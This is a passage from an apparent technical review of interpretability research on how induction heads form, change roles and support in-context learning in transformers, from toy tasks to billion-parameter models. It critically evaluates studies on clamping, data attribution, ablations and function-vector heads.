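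| Copying | The first layer's contribution and matching | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's contribution and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth fall |
| Attention to the correct label | Copying | A smooth fall |

They concluded that the sudden drop in loss comes mainly from three interacting parts. The first layer has to attend to the previous token and pass on information about it. The induction head has to match its query to the right key, and it has to copy the label it attends to into the output. In this account, no part has to be perfect before the others can start learning, but the loss can't fall far until all three work to some extent.

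Researchers had mostly studied how the head finds its target and assumed that copying was easy. The copying result also shows how snapshots can mislead. When the experimenters took snapshots from ordinary training and gave each one perfect attention to the correct label, copying still seemed to appear suddenly. In the clamped run, it improved smoothly from the start. Copying has no sudden transition of its own, and in ordinary training it is held back because the head isn't yet attending to the right label.

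The evidence for exactly three parts depends on judging the shapes of loss curves, so it is less precise than the table may suggest. Clamping the first layer also gave the second layer cleaner information than usual, which made the remaining task easier. Supplying more of the supposed circuit didn't always help. When the researchers forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying.

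The division into parts explained how changes in the data affected training. Using more characters or more labels delayed the drop. With the other parts clamped, extra characters slowed matching but not copying, while extra labels slowed copying but not matching.

### Reducing training to 19 numbers

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its task, a model receives N pairs of items and labels and must then give the label of one of the items. The items and labels are random vectors, so the model again has to use the context.

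The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear layer. Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps different kinds of information separate. If each vector has D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 for D = 64. The paper proves that under certain assumptions, training can be described by 19 numbers, whatever the size of D.

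The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way doesn't change the distribution of the data, so it must not change the average training update either. The only square matrices that stay the same under every rotation are multiples of the identity matrix. A block of D² weights that compares one item with another can therefore only grow or shrink as a whole, so one number describes it. Some blocks that handle positions need two numbers, because a fixed matrix links each label's position to that of its item.

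The result requires all weights to start at zero and every update to average over all possible data. In practice, training uses random samples, but the trained weights still had the predicted structure.

Three of the 19 numbers became much larger than the rest, and together they form an induction head:

| Parameter | What it does as it grows |
|---|---|
| α₃ | Makes each label attend to the item just before it in the first layer |
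| β₂ | Makes the final item attend to the label that follows its earlier occurrence |
| γ₃ | Outputs the label that the second layer has retrieved |

These three numbers correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. The researchers then trained the model again with the other 16 numbers fixed at zero. The loss fell in nearly the same way, but slightly earlier. The induction head can therefore form without the other parameters. This doesn't establish that the head is the only possible solution, which could be tested by fixing the three numbers at zero and training the other 16.

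The paper also proves that when only these three numbers are trained, they grow in a fixed order. An untrained model attends to everything equally, so its second layer retrieves an average of all the items and labels. This average includes the correct label, which gives γ₃ a weak but useful signal proportional to 1/N. Once γ₃ has grown, β₂ gets a signal proportional to 1/N², because the first layer's retrieval is also still spread across the context. After both have grown, α₃ grows quickly.

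For long contexts, the total time grows with the square of the number of pairs, so twice as many pairs take about four times as long. (This proof adds assumptions, including that the vectors are all at right angles and the answer is always in the last pair.)

That prediction doesn't carry over directly to language models. According to the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates before induction heads appear by about 35%, but increases the number of tokens by about 30%. One likely reason is that the synthetic task has only one answer per sequence, so a longer context adds distractions but nothing more to learn from. A language model makes a prediction at every position, and longer texts contain more repeated pairs that it can predict by copying.

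### When a simpler solution gets in the way

A plateau can have causes other than waiting for several parts to develop. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) found one by training small transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. They generated each training sequence from a new chain with random probabilities, usually with two or three possible tokens, so the model had to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself.

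Consider the sequence a b a b a b b a. Each token appears four times, so counting single tokens gives b a probability of about 50%. Counting pairs is much more informative, since b has followed a in all three earlier cases. If any probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate for b is

(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

The general formula adds one to the number of times the pair has occurred, then divides by the number of possible tokens plus the number of times any token has followed the current one.

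A two-layer model can do this with what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. The head attends to *all* the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one, so its output reflects how often each continuation occurred. It has to get these proportions right, whereas a standard induction test checks whether a head finds one particular token.

The models began by giving every token the same probability. They soon learned to count single tokens, and their loss then barely improved for a long time. It dropped rapidly again when they switched to counting pairs, which one-layer models never did. The researchers identified these stages by comparing each model's predictions with those each strategy would make.

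To test whether single-token counting helped or hindered the later solution, the researchers changed the training data so that single-token counts carried no useful information. The models then learned to count pairs much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of data. This suggests that single-token counting had delayed pair counting.

Their analysis of a simplified model offers an explanation. Early updates push the first layer to attend mainly to the current token while the second layer still attends evenly to all tokens, so the model counts single tokens. The first layer gets a clear signal to look one token back only after the second layer has begun to match tokens. When single-token counts are uninformative, the early push towards the current token is much weaker.

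The change in the data may also have made the pair statistics easier to learn, so some of the speed-up could come from this and not from removing the competing solution. With two possible tokens, both can be equally common in the long run only if switching from a to b is as likely as switching from b to a. Each chain then has one unknown probability instead of two.

A circuit may appear late partly because the model first learned a simpler solution, so a sudden fall in loss doesn't by itself show that the circuit's parts have just come together.

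### When in-context learning fades

Solutions can also compete after an induction circuit has formed. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a similar image task but gave each of 12,800 kinds of character a permanent label, so the model could either read the answer from the context or learn it during training.

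To see which strategy a model used, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the model followed the swapped labels, as an induction circuit would. Much later, it gave the label it had learned for that character. But it still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context, so its final strategy combined memory with copying.

The second-layer heads barely changed during this switch. They kept copying labels, while the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own positions. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier snapshots, it reproduced the behaviour of both periods. The same heads first supported in-context learning and later supported a partly memorised strategy.

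Sharing these heads also helped in-context learning develop. In this set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own and depended on the slower strategy developing alongside it. The two strategies therefore cooperated at first and competed later. Finding induction heads late in training doesn't show that a model still uses them for in-context learning. The strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning may also have helped produce it.

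### Do the results apply to language models?

These studies provide the strongest support for the claim that forming an induction circuit produces in-context learning. Supplying parts of the circuit makes the loss fall sooner, and a model in which only the circuit can be trained still learns the task. But the researchers designed the tasks so that few other solutions would work. In the 2024 image task, in-context learning was also the only way to get a lower loss than guessing.

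Even that task had an unusual alternative solution. When Singh and colleagues clamped one head so that it attended only to the wrong label, the model still learned the task by copying both labels and then subtracting the wrong one. A model trained on ordinary language has far more ways to reduce the loss, including learning grammar and memorising facts.

By 2026, several teams had intervened on induction circuits in models trained on real text. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed how much certain tokens counted when training a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters. They first measured which tokens most affected the induction circuit, and many of these were in repeated phrases. Giving those tokens no weight almost completely prevented induction heads from forming, while two or four times the usual weight made the heads form sooner and more strongly. Models trained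 with normal token weights usually had one induction head, and those trained with four times the weight often had three.

This result, from four models at each setting, shows that the data control whether the circuit forms. It is weaker evidence of what the circuit contributes, because removing the training signal for repeated phrases would also hinder any other mechanism learned from them.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* describes a similar intervention and also measures in-context learning. The paper estimates how much each training sample contributed to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless strings. The researchers then retrained the models, either ignoring or duplicating these samples, which made up at most 10% of the data. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the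 heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or duplicating the same number of random samples had little effect.

The in-context learning score, based on how much the loss falls later in a text, moved in the same direction as the strength of the heads. This is weaker evidence for the link than the direct causal evidence the paper claims, because the intervention changed the data, and repetitive text could also improve later predictions by strengthening other mechanisms. The paper acknowledges that hidden common causes remain possible. The choice of samples mainly affected how fast the heads formed, since they eventually reached similar strengths in all versions.

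Two other approaches change how much a model needs to learn to copy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* discourages copying during training. *Copy-Paste Language Models* supplies a separate copying component, and far fewer induction heads then form. This second result fits the idea that induction heads compete with other solutions, because they are less useful when another component already copies.

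The most direct intervention on the circuit in a language model is in *What Survives the Reset*. Its researchers trained a 127-million-parameter "donor" model on 100 million words of English. They then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer and trained it on 30 million words of new text. It did much better than a model that started from random weights. To find out why, they transferred or removed parts of the donor before this second stage:

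| Model at the start of the second stage | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| Random weights plus the donor's first layer | 14% |
| The same, plus six random heads from the donor | 37% |
| The donor's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| The donor with those same parts randomised | 6% |
| Random weights plus a hand-built induction circuit | 102% |

Later heads depend on the first layer, which supplies a constant signal that previous-token heads use to attend by position. Induction heads also need this signal. Transferring a whole layer could transfer other useful knowledge too, so the hand-built circuit is the best evidence. The researchers wrote it using measurements of how the donor's circuit worked, without copying any of its weights. It therefore contained no knowledge of English, but it still gave the new model the donor's full advantage.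 Median perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 88.4 to 70.5, equivalent to a drop of about 0.23 nats in average loss.

The advantage shrank as models with random starting weights formed their own induction circuits, and after 300 million words of second-stage training the donor was only about 1% ahead. We would expect this if an early circuit gives a model a head start on something it would learn anyway.

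The experiment shows that having an induction circuit early improves language modelling, but the researchers measured only perplexity. If the circuit helps by making in-context learning develop earlier, the improvement should be larger late in a text than near its beginning. Comparing losses at different positions would test this. Few-shot performance would need to be tested separately.

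## How induction heads change during the training of three 1B-parameter models

In the image task with permanent labels, the same heads kept copying while the model's strategy changed around them. Larger language models can do the reverse and keep the ability to continue a repeated sequence while the heads behind it change. Yongzhong Xu describes this in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which follows three public models through their training:

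| Model | Attention heads | Training text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | The Pile | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | DCLM | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | DCLM | 5,117 billion |

The Pile and DCLM are large public text collections. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLP blocks and sends each token through only 8 of them, so about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters are active for each token.

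Xu reports using ten checkpoints per model, spaced more widely as training goes on, but the paper lists nine each for Pythia and OLMo and eight for OLMoE. OLMoE's developers published no checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, and by then the model already had induction heads, so nobody outside the project can see them form.

### What a selectivity of 50× means

Each of the 2,000 test texts is 256 tokens long. It contains a random pair A B among filler tokens and ends with a second A, so the model should predict B. Xu measures how much each head attends from the final A to several targets, including B, the earlier A and the first token of the text. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a companion paper on the method, defines selectivity as

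selectivity = attention to the target / (1 / (T − k))

where T is the number of tokens and k is the number of target positions. A head counts as an induction head if its selectivity for B is at least 50×.

A score of 50× requires only about 20% of a head's attention to go to B, because with 256 tokens and one target, a head that puts all its attention on B scores 255×. The cutoff of 0.3 in *What Survives the Reset* would correspond to about 77×, although that study used repeated sequences instead of a single repeated pair.

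The published formula also can't be the one Xu used, because the papers report selectivities of 585× for the first token and about 98 million for the previous token. Xu presumably divided by the average attention the head actually gave to other positions. If this average leaves out the first token, a head could pass with very little attention to B. For example, a head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token, 5% to B and the remaining 5% equally to the other 254 positions would have a selectivity of 254× for B.

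The screen ignores what a head writes, so by itself it supports only the attention claim.

Xu estimated the selectivity that heads reach by chance by replacing B with a random target position 500 times. At five checkpoints of Pythia 1B, the 99th percentile of these random scores stayed between 1.45× and 2.08×. This is good evidence that one threshold can be used throughout training, at least in that model. The highest random score varied from 7× to 767×, because a random target sometimes falls where a head happens to concentrate its attention.

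The 50× threshold came from ablations on Pythia 410M, where removing all 11 heads above it reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero. Xu then checked it on the three larger models, where removing the heads above 50× eliminated 94% of Pythia's accuracy, 95% of OLMo's and all of OLMoE's. The random targets don't explain the choice of threshold, since 33 of the larger Pythia model's 128 heads exceeded the chance level at the end of training and only three exceeded 50×.

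### Early and final induction heads

Two thirds of the final induction heads passed the screen within the first 0.3 to 2% of training. This figure excludes early induction heads that did not last to the end.

Xu therefore screened every head again at each checkpoint and compared the first set of induction heads with the last. The Jaccard overlap (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30× to 100×, so the result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff.

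These sets are tiny, with only three or four heads at the end, and similar scores can conceal different histories. Pythia's results fit a first set of five heads, of which two stayed, plus one that joined later. That makes two shared heads out of six. In OLMo, no head dropped out, and the overlap is low only because others joined. (The OLMo numbers also conflict. Xu dates its first induction heads to about 10 billion tokens, but reports that two of the final three had passed by then. With no dropouts, that would make the overlap 0.67.)

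The changes in individual heads are much clearer:

| Model | Head | Selectivity for B when induction heads formed | At the end | What the head became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | L4H4 | 172× | 182× | Remained an induction head |
| Pythia | L5H7 | 164× | About 50× | Attention sink |
| OLMo | L12H8 | 1× | 56× | Induction head |
| OLMoE | L7H15 | 165× | 3× | Duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE | L6H1 | 156× | 1× | Duplicate-token head |
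| OLMoE | L10H2 | 59× | 20× | Attention sink |
| OLMoE | L9H8 | 25× | 165× | Induction head |

L7H15 and L6H1 had been the two most selective induction heads in OLMoE. Their decline can't be explained by small fluctuations around the threshold.

An attention sink is a head that attends mainly to the first token, whatever the text contains. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to must still put its weight somewhere. Once a head became a sink, it remained one. Between the formation of induction heads and the end of training, the number of sinks rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. The rise was abrupt in OLMo. Under a slightly looser threshold for counting sinks, they made up about 7% of its heads at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion. None of the three models had a sink in its first two layers at any point.

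Xu presents these findings as a refinement of the 2022 account by Olsson and colleagues, which Xu reads as saying that induction heads form during the phase change and persist. Their argument concerns when such heads appear and doesn't require the same ones to last. Xu also describes their study as attribution work on models with at most 100 million parameters, but it relied on ablations and training snapshots and included models with up to 13 billion.

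### Removing heads that have changed

A head could lose its stripe and still affect the model's accuracy, so Xu set groups of heads to zero and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. The last column gives the change as a share of the finished model's accuracy, which was 4.05% for Pythia and 4.80% for OLMoE.

| Heads removed | Change at formation (points) | Change at the end (points) | Share of final accuracy |
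|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads, now sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 | +7% |
| OLMoE: former induction heads, now sinks or duplicate-token heads | −10.3 | −4.0 | −83% |
| OLMoE: L6H1 alone, now a duplicate-token head | n/a | −3.1 | −65% |
| OLMoE: L10H2 alone, now a sink | n/a | −0.3 | −6% |
| OLMoE: L3H15 alone, always a duplicate-token head | n/a | −3.2 | −67% |
| OLMoE: heads that became induction heads later | −1.7 | −4.3 | −90% |

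In Pythia, the three heads that became sinks had been important for copying but later lost that importance. Ablating them only in the finished model would not show that they had ever been part of the circuit.

OLMoE shows the opposite risk, that a search for the stripe can miss heads that matter. L6H1 had lost its stripe completely, but removing it still eliminated about two thirds of the model's accuracy on the task. L3H15's selectivity for B never exceeded 1×, so a search for the stripe would miss it at every checkpoint, yet removing it did just as much damage. Removing random heads from the same layer lowered accuracy by only 0.48 points on average. Former induction heads differed in importance even within OLMoE, although the difference had first seemed to be between the two models. The head that became a sink hardly mattered, while the duplicate-token head did.

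The shares don't add up to 100% because copying can fail when any one of several necessary parts is missing, so they don't measure each head's contribution.

### Accuracy near the floor

With 2,000 texts, one percentage point is 20 answers. The fully trained Pythia model got 81 right, OLMo 20 and OLMoE 96. OLMo had so few correct answers that damage would barely show in its accuracy, and it had no former induction heads to test.

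These scores are still far above chance. A and B come from a range of 9,900 tokens, so guessing among them would be right about 0.01% of the time. But the models assigned B very little probability on average. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) reports a loss of 9.92 nats for Pythia on the same texts, which is worse than the 9.2 nats it would get by spreading the probability equally over the 9,900 tokens.

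Removing heads at formation lowered Pythia's accuracy by 10.2 points, so its accuracy must have been at least 10.2% then and more than halved by the end of training. OLMoE's must have more than halved too. Xu calls the induction ability stable while its implementation changes. The ability did persist, but on this test it became weaker or the models became less likely to use it.

Some evidence favours the second possibility. When Xu removed one set of random heads from Pythia as a control, accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Eight other random sets gave accuracies between 0.65% and 28.3%, with a mean of 8.0%. The finished model can evidently copy much better than it normally does, and some heads seem to interfere with copying. Copy suppression is an obvious possible cause, but Xu didn't screen for it and couldn't find a consistent explanation.

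This variation also weakens the Pythia result. The three former induction heads clearly matter much less than they once did, but the controls vary so much that a one-point loss, about a quarter of the remaining accuracy, could easily go undetected. The evidence for L3H15 and L6H1 is stronger, since each result was about 5.5 standard deviations below its controls, but Xu used only four to eight control sets per test, too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely.

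In the later paper, Xu recommends judging ablations mainly by the correct token's logit, which can't hit a floor as accuracy can. But this logit also changes when all the logits shift together. In one of Xu's natural-text tests, removing nine heads from Pythia lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0 but raised the loss by only 0.05 nats. Xu attributes the difference to later layers compensating for the missing heads, but a shift shared by most logits could produce the same numbers. The log-probability of B avoids both problems, and repeating the OLMoE tests with it would be an easy improvement.

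### How a duplicate-token head could help

Xu's explanation for the OLMoE results is that finding the earlier occurrence of the current token is a step in induction, so L6H1 changed function within the circuit. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the usual account, in which the circuit needs a previous-token head but doesn't need a duplicate-token head.

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) also describes a position-based version of the induction circuit, in which a duplicate-token head supplies the induction head's query. This version is less likely in OLMoE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream, although a model can derive some position information in other ways.

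L3H15 might instead pass on the identity of the current token, as similar heads seemed to do in Redwood's two-layer model. It could also affect the prediction through later layers without involving an induction head.

The order of the layers is consistent with the first two explanations, because L3H15 comes before all four of OLMoE's final induction heads (in layers 5, 7, 9 and 12) and L6H1 comes before three of them. But Xu reports no path test showing where either head's output goes.

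The closest path test is in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced the names circuit in GPT-2 small. Previous-token heads acted through the induction heads' keys, as the usual account predicts. Duplicate-token heads worked alongside the induction heads, and both sent information, mostly about position, to later heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. Replacing the outputs of both kinds of head with outputs that carried a different position signal had at least 88% of the effect of replacing the later heads' outputs. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The researchers say they left out some checks needed to confirm what these heads do. The result shows that duplicate-token heads can help a model without sending information to its induction heads, but the names task requires more than copying.

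Path patching could show whether L3H15 in OLMoE passes a position or a token's identity to the four induction heads. A researcher would replace L3H15's output only where it enters those heads' queries, much as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested queries, keys and values separately. Using the output from a text with the first A B in a different place would test for position, and using the output from a text with a different token in A's place would test for identity. If neither replacement changed B's log-probability, L3H15 would probably matter for some other reason.

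The evidence that induction heads are connected to previous-token heads is also indirect in these models. Xu removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each model, and accuracy on the induction task fell to zero in Pythia and OLMo and to 0.30% in OLMoE. The random controls for this test have exactly the same results as the controls for removing the three or four induction heads, so Xu seems to have reused them. They are a poor match for this test because the previous-token heads are more numerous than the induction heads and mostly in earlier layers.

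Removing early heads can greatly reduce a model's accuracy, whatever function those heads serve. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Xu tested whether OLMo could continue sequences such as the days of the week. Removing five random heads from the same early layers as the chosen heads reduced accuracy by 57.5 points on average.

That paper also gives a reason to think the damage to induction was more specific in two of the models. On the names task, removing the previous-token heads *raised* accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE, so these models weren't simply broken. In Pythia, the same intervention cost 82 points, and general damage remains a serious possibility. (Xu used mean ablation for the names task and zero ablation for induction, so the comparison isn't exact.)

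### Patterns that appear before or after their function

Xu also took heads that had a clear role at the end of training and tested them at earlier checkpoints. After 1 billion tokens, Pythia's previous-token heads already had an average selectivity of 74×, but removing them did no harm, and the loss even fell compared with random controls, perhaps because nothing used their output yet. Pythia's strongest final induction head had a selectivity of only 3.9× at about that point and didn't pass 50× until about 6 billion tokens. The previous-token pattern may therefore have been in place before the head that would use it, which would fit what Singh and colleagues found by clamping parts of the circuit.

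After 2 billion tokens, the OLMo heads that later became attention sinks gave the first token less attention than they gave an average position, but removing them lowered accuracy far more than removing random heads did. In OLMoE, the heads that end up as sinks still mattered as a group late in training. Xu's claim that a sink has retired should therefore be limited to the induction task, since a head that is useless for copying can still do something the model needs.

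### Role changes in other models

Other studies support the finding that heads change roles more than they support Xu's explanation of the duplicate-token heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training and found many that started with high induction scores and later became function-vector heads, which carry task information. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse change. Xu's screen has no category for function-vector heads, so it would show only that such a head had lost its induction pattern.

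Turnover doesn't seem to happen in every model. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that induction heads kept their role throughout training, even when the researchers changed the data to strengthen or weaken them. The paper describes this as a preliminary observation and suggests that circuits in small models are more rigid.

Xu also found a stable set of heads in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, which its developer had trained on one collection of web text and then on another. The same five heads exceeded 50× before and after the second stage. That stage was short (about 0.5 billion tokens) and began when the model was already well trained, so the result shows only that a modest change of data needn't disturb an established set of heads.

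The number of heads a model needs can also change without a visible change in performance. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that could carry the answer to a task. In one small recurrent network, that set shrank from four units to three between two checkpoints while accuracy stayed at or near 100%. They also compared ten training runs of a language model that differed only in random seed. One run carried the answer in a single attention head, with 99% accuracy, and another carried it in five, with 97% accuracy.

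Xu had only one run of each 1-billion-parameter model, and another run might produce different induction heads. In all six of Xu's runs of a 51-million-parameter model, the model learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, but the method identified a different set of heads each time. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers, where most of Xu's induction heads are, vary most between retrained models. Another run of OLMoE might well have no counterpart to L6H1. Xu therefore claims only that heads that become sinks stop contributing to induction and that heads that become duplicate-token heads continue to contribute. The evidence about duplicate-token heads comes from OLMoE alone.

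## Whether induction heads explain few-shot learning in larger models

In Xu's test, the model only had to repeat a token. Neither this test nor the falling-loss results of Olsson and colleagues show whether induction heads also let a large model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Since 2024, several teams have tested this by removing induction heads from models with billions of parameters and counting how many few-shot questions the models still answer correctly.

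### Removing the top 1% of heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens four times and ranked the heads by prefix-matching score alone. About 3% of Llama's heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scored 0.98. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with averages from ordinary prose. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

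The first tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to know from training. A prompt might label "X H X H" as "Foo" and "Z E W F" as "Bar", then ask for the label of a new sequence. In other tasks, the label depended on the categories of the words in a pair. A fruit with an animal was "Foo", and furniture with a profession was "Bar". In the two-class version, "mango monkey" never appeared as an example when the question was "mango shark", so matching identical words couldn't give the answer.

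| Task for Llama-3-8B (number of examples) | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters (10) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Nested letters, as in "X B V B X" (10) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, two classes (10) | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four classes (20) | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

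The paper's headline drop of about 32% is the 31.6-percentage-point fall in the first row, after the researchers removed about ten heads. Guessing would give 50% on the two-class tasks, so Llama lost most of the accuracy it had gained from the letter-pattern examples. InternLM2-20B lost up to 18.2 points on the two-class tasks when the researchers removed the top 1% of heads, and at most 1.4 points when they removed random heads.

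Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They measured how much ten examples improved performance over a prompt with none, and how much of that benefit each ablation removed. In Llama, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit on telling subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On movie-review sentiment, the loss was 113%, which means the model did worse with ten examples than with none. Hate-speech detection was an exception, with no clear difference between removing the top heads and removing random ones.

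These percentages can exaggerate small effects. If a model gets 80% right without examples and 84% with them, an ablation that lowers the second score to 82% counts as removing half the benefit. An ablation can also change the measured benefit by changing the model's score without examples. This partly explains why, on one task, removing random heads from InternLM2-20B seemed to do more harm than removing induction heads.

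A cleaner version of the test replaced "Yes" and "No" with "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn from the examples what the labels meant. Llama could do this on only three of the seven tasks. On those three, removing the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy by around 20%, much more than removing random heads did.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing an induction head also removes anything else the head does. Crosbie and Shutova therefore used attention knockout, which leaves a head in place but stops it from attending to chosen positions. They set the attention scores for the chosen positions to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those positions zero weight.

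In the word-pair tasks, they blocked each token from attending to any token that had directly followed an earlier token of the same category. A fruit could no longer attend to the animals that had followed other fruits, and the final colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. The blocked pattern is a looser form of the usual induction pattern, which requires identical tokens. They had seen heads attend this way. For example, at the last part of "grape", Llama's highest-scoring induction head attended to words that had followed other fruits.

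| Top 3% of heads, ten examples | Drop when the heads are removed | Drop when only the pattern is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 39.8 points | 32.6 points |
| Llama, word pairs | 30.0 points | 17.2 points |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 15.6 points | 26.9 points |
| InternLM2, word pairs | 6.5 points | 12.3 points |

The Llama results are good evidence that much of the damage comes from losing this attention pattern. The InternLM2 results are harder to interpret, because blocking the pattern did more harm than removing the heads. Crosbie and Shutova infer that these heads depend heavily on the pattern. The knockout could instead make the heads' output misleading, because it increases the weight on the remaining positions, which mean ablation does not do. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the blocked positions, the softmax redistributes that 80% among the others,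 which then count five times as much as before.

The knockout also doesn't show whether a head copies the label it attends to, because a head that uses the labels to identify the task would lose its information too. Blocking an equal number of other positions would help rule out general disruption, but it wouldn't distinguish between these two kinds of head.

### Which answers change

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* repeats the pattern tasks on Llama-3.1-8B but reports accuracy separately for sequences with and without a pattern. On the letter tasks, removing the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy by 75 to 77 points on sequences with a pattern and raised it by 15 to 38 points on those without one. The model had become much more likely to answer that there was no pattern. Since the two classes were the same size, overall accuracy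 fell by 19 to 31 points, in line with the earlier study.

Removing random heads and random neurons together hardly changed the results on real patterns, but part of the damage may still be general. The study counted only the token right after the question as the answer, and the model produced broken output on the letter tasks as researchers removed more heads. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this problem by comparing only the probabilities of the possible labels.

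Bajaj and colleagues tested recall order. Their prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each list followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. The score was the chance that the model, after recalling one letter, continued with the next letter in the list.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
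|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing 50 induction heads does much more harm than removing 50 random heads in three of the four models. With 100 heads removed, removing random heads does nearly as much harm in some models and more in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the test then provides little evidence about induction. Bajaj and colleagues chose their random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores but, unlike Crosbie and Shutova, don't report matching the heads by layer.

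In another test, models received 500 words in random order, followed by a repeat of the word from the middle of the list. The test measured the probability they gave to the word that had come after it in the list. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, removing 30 induction heads reduced this probability from 0.071 to 0.002, while removing 30 random heads reduced it to 0.022. Removing 100 random heads reduced it to 0.005, so the difference between removing induction heads and random heads had almost disappeared here too. In most of the other models, removing random heads raised the probability, which may mean that some of those heads normally suppress copying.

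Copying a list is few-shot learning only in the sense that the examples lead the model to copy. These results confirm that large models depend on induction heads for ordered recall, but they don't cover cases where the answer isn't in the prompt.

### Function-vector heads

To answer "wet" with "dry" after seeing "hot: cold" and "big: small", a model has to recognise that the task is to give opposites. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that some attention heads carry a compact representation of such a task, called a function vector. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) recounts that adding the vector for opposites to a prompt with no such examples can make a model produce opposites.

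Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head as follows:

1. They run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task and average the head's output.
2. They shuffle the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small".
3. They run the model on the shuffled prompt, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
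4. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over prompts and tasks.

If the probability of "dry" is 0.05 on the shuffled prompt and 0.09 after the replacement, the head scores 0.04 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads on 26 tasks and measured the effects of ablation on 19 others, to avoid testing heads on the tasks used to choose them.

One study of 12 models classified the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the scores were still related. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked just as high on function-vector score.

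Removing heads with high induction scores also removes some that carry information about the task, which makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also ran a second version of each ablation, in which they kept any head in the top 2% on the other measure and removed the next head on the list instead.

Without this exclusion, removing induction heads generally hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With the exclusion, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still substantially reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects, and the gap between them widened as models grew.

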